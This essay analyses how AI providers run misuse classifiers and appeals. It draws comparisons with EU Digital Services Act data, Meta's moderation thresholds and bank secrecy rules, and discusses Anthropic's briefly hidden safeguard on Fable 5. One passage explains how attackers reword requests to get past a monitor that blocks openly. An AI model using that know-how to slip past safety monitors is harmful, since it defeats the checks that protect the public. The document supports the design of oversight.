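These figures are weak evidence about misuse monitors. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't break the total down by reason. A wrongful ban based on location, for example, provides no information about a biology classifier's threshold.

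Human review of every appeal appears feasible. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day, which 37 reviewers could read at the earlier rate of 60 cases each a day. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans by hand would be impractical.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government data requests and child-safety reports for the same six months but gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports on complaints from European users separately, because EU law requires it.

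### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users of online platforms several of the protections that Ault lacked. *Article 17* requires a company that removes someone's content or suspends their account to send a statement of reasons identifying the conduct and the law or rule it broke. *Article 20* gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a removal, a loss of payments, or the suspension of an account or of all or part of the service. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding.

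The Act only partly covers AI services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as within the Act's scope. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and confirms that users can challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20. The duties were written for posts and accounts, and it isn't obvious that sending one request to a weaker model counts as suspending part of a service.

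The Digital Services Act has produced far more data on appeals than AI providers have. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, using only complaints to very large platforms that disclosed the outcome.

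Reversal rates varied widely around the average. On appeal, YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions, TikTok 46% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. These rates depend partly on which decisions users appeal, so they don't show that SHEIN's first decisions were ten times as bad as YouTube's. SHEIN's sellers may appeal mainly when they can prove that a product is allowed. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints that it considered manifestly unfounded. If it did receive that many hopeless appeals, they would lower its reversal rate without making its original decisions any better.

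Independent review produces rates that are just as hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one of the dispute bodies between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre ruled for the user in 88% of cases, but in 72% of all cases it did so by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. It overturned 59% of decisions when it could read the content, but only 35% of the account suspensions it could review. The 35% figure rests on fewer than 150 cases, out of more than 5,000 eligible requests.

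A default ruling doesn't show whether the original decision was right, though it may be a fair remedy for a user whose platform won't cooperate. Anyone who used the Centre's rulings as labels would therefore have to discard nearly three-quarters of them.

It may not be much of a remedy either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, measures how often platforms ended up handling content as another body, User Rights, recommended. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then a banned AI user would probably have moved to another provider.

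Eder and colleagues think dispute bodies' rulings can help platforms set thresholds. When a body explains its decisions, a platform can look for patterns in them and adjust its automated systems.

### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require more confidence before removing content. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review. Meta estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes.

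Meta also estimates how much harmful content it misses, using what it calls prevalence (the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule). Violent and graphic content was the category that changed most.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
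| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% of Facebook removals | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | more than doubled for a short time because of a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% of Facebook removals | 0.20–0.21% |

Violent content's share of views was thus about three times as large in mid-2026 as before the change. The higher thresholds probably caused only part of this increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed that quarter's increase to the company's effort to reduce mistakes, and said Meta had since taken steps to limit the increase. By then, US mistakes were down by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the next increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. The fall at the end of the year followed adjustments to Meta's detection technology, according to its *Integrity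 Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributed the latest rise to events in the world.

The number of mistakes would also have fallen without a more accurate monitor, because Meta was removing much less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. The share of removals that were mistaken is a better measure of accuracy, and it seems to have improved modestly, from 10–20% to about 9% on Facebook.

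Still, most other kinds of harmful content barely increased in the first half of 2025. Bullying's share of views on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. For less severe violations, Meta seems to have spared many users a wrongful removal with a fairly small increase in harmful content.

An AI provider could copy this approach for mild misuse, such as spam, but not for weapons. Meta can measure how much violent content it misses because such content is common enough that a random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 90 cases at early 2025 levels. A sample of the same size would probably contain no attempts to build a biological weapon, so a provider that loosened its threshold wouldn't detect the additional misses before they caused harm.

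### What banks can tell their customers

A card issuer can often correct a false decline within seconds, before the shopper leaves the till. It texts the cardholder to ask whether they made the purchase, and if they reply yes, the card works on the next attempt. The reply also gives the issuer a reliable label for the transaction.

Money-laundering law takes the opposite approach. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not tell anyone involved in it about the report. In Britain, bank staff who reveal a report and so endanger an investigation commit the crime of "tipping off", which carries up to two years in prison. The aim is to stop launderers from moving their money or destroying evidence. But an honest customer can't correct a report they don't know about, and the bank can't learn from their explanation.

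The secrecy also makes it harder to explain a closed account. British rules that took effect in April 2026 require banks to give customers at least 90 days' notice and a specific reason before ending a new payment account contract. But there are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, and a bank doesn't have to give a reason if doing so would be unlawful. Customers wrongly suspected of a serious crime, who most need an explanation, may therefore not get one.

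If a user may be designing a weapon, 90 days' notice is too long, so an AI provider can cut off access immediately and explain afterwards. For lesser violations it can warn first, as Google says it does with Gemini. If the provider has referred a user to the police, it has good reason to keep the referral secret while they investigate. That doesn't justify hiding the block, because a real attacker will notice it anyway when the model stops answering.

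### Anthropic's hidden safeguards

Anthropic hid one safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers about building frontier AI systems. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that the methods included steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations) and changes to the user's prompt. The day after launching the model in June 2026, the company announced that it would make the safeguard visible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason.

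Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (Willison, 2026). It said an invisible one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

The argument for secrecy has some merit. Suppose each reworded attack has an 8.6% chance of getting past a monitor, as in the earlier example. If the monitor blocks openly, an attacker who tries ten versions can see which one worked. If the model instead gives ten plausible answers, nine of them quietly weakened, the attacker has to work out which one is intact, so the provider has less need to block every borderline request.

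But the advantage of secrecy depends on how hard the answers are to check. Someone building an AI system can run the code and measure the results, or put the same question to another model, so secrecy would probably slow a determined competitor rather than stop one. Secrecy would protect much better against someone growing a virus, who would need weeks of laboratory work to find out that an instruction was wrong. Yet Anthropic made its biology safeguards visible from the start and hid the one against AI development, where hiding was likely to achieve less.

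Hidden flags also do more harm to wrongly flagged users. Suppose a visible false positive costs a user $5, while a hidden one costs $200 because an engineer on $60 an hour spends more than three hours looking for a fault in their own work. A hidden safeguard would then have to flag fewer than one-fortieth as many honest users to do less total harm. Anthropic hasn't published false-positive rates for either version, so nobody outside the company can compare them.

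The harm extends beyond those users. Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but anyone who received a poor answer about machine learning could now wonder whether it was deliberate. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried the restrictions and the secrecy around them would get in the way of academic research. For example, a researcher who tested Fable 5 without knowing that its performance was limited would publish the wrong result.

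The strongest objection to hiding a safeguard is that users can't appeal flags they don't know about, and their appeals would reveal its mistakes. This makes a claim of "very few false positives" hard to test when users most depend on it. Anthropic could still have had experts label a sample of the flags, but those experts wouldn't have known what each user was working on.

Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. A provider can tell users that it flagged a request, name the broad category and offer an appeal without revealing the score, the threshold or the phrases that trigger the monitor. An attacker can still learn something from each refusal, but needs to send many variations to learn much. The provider can watch for accounts that do this and limit their attempts.
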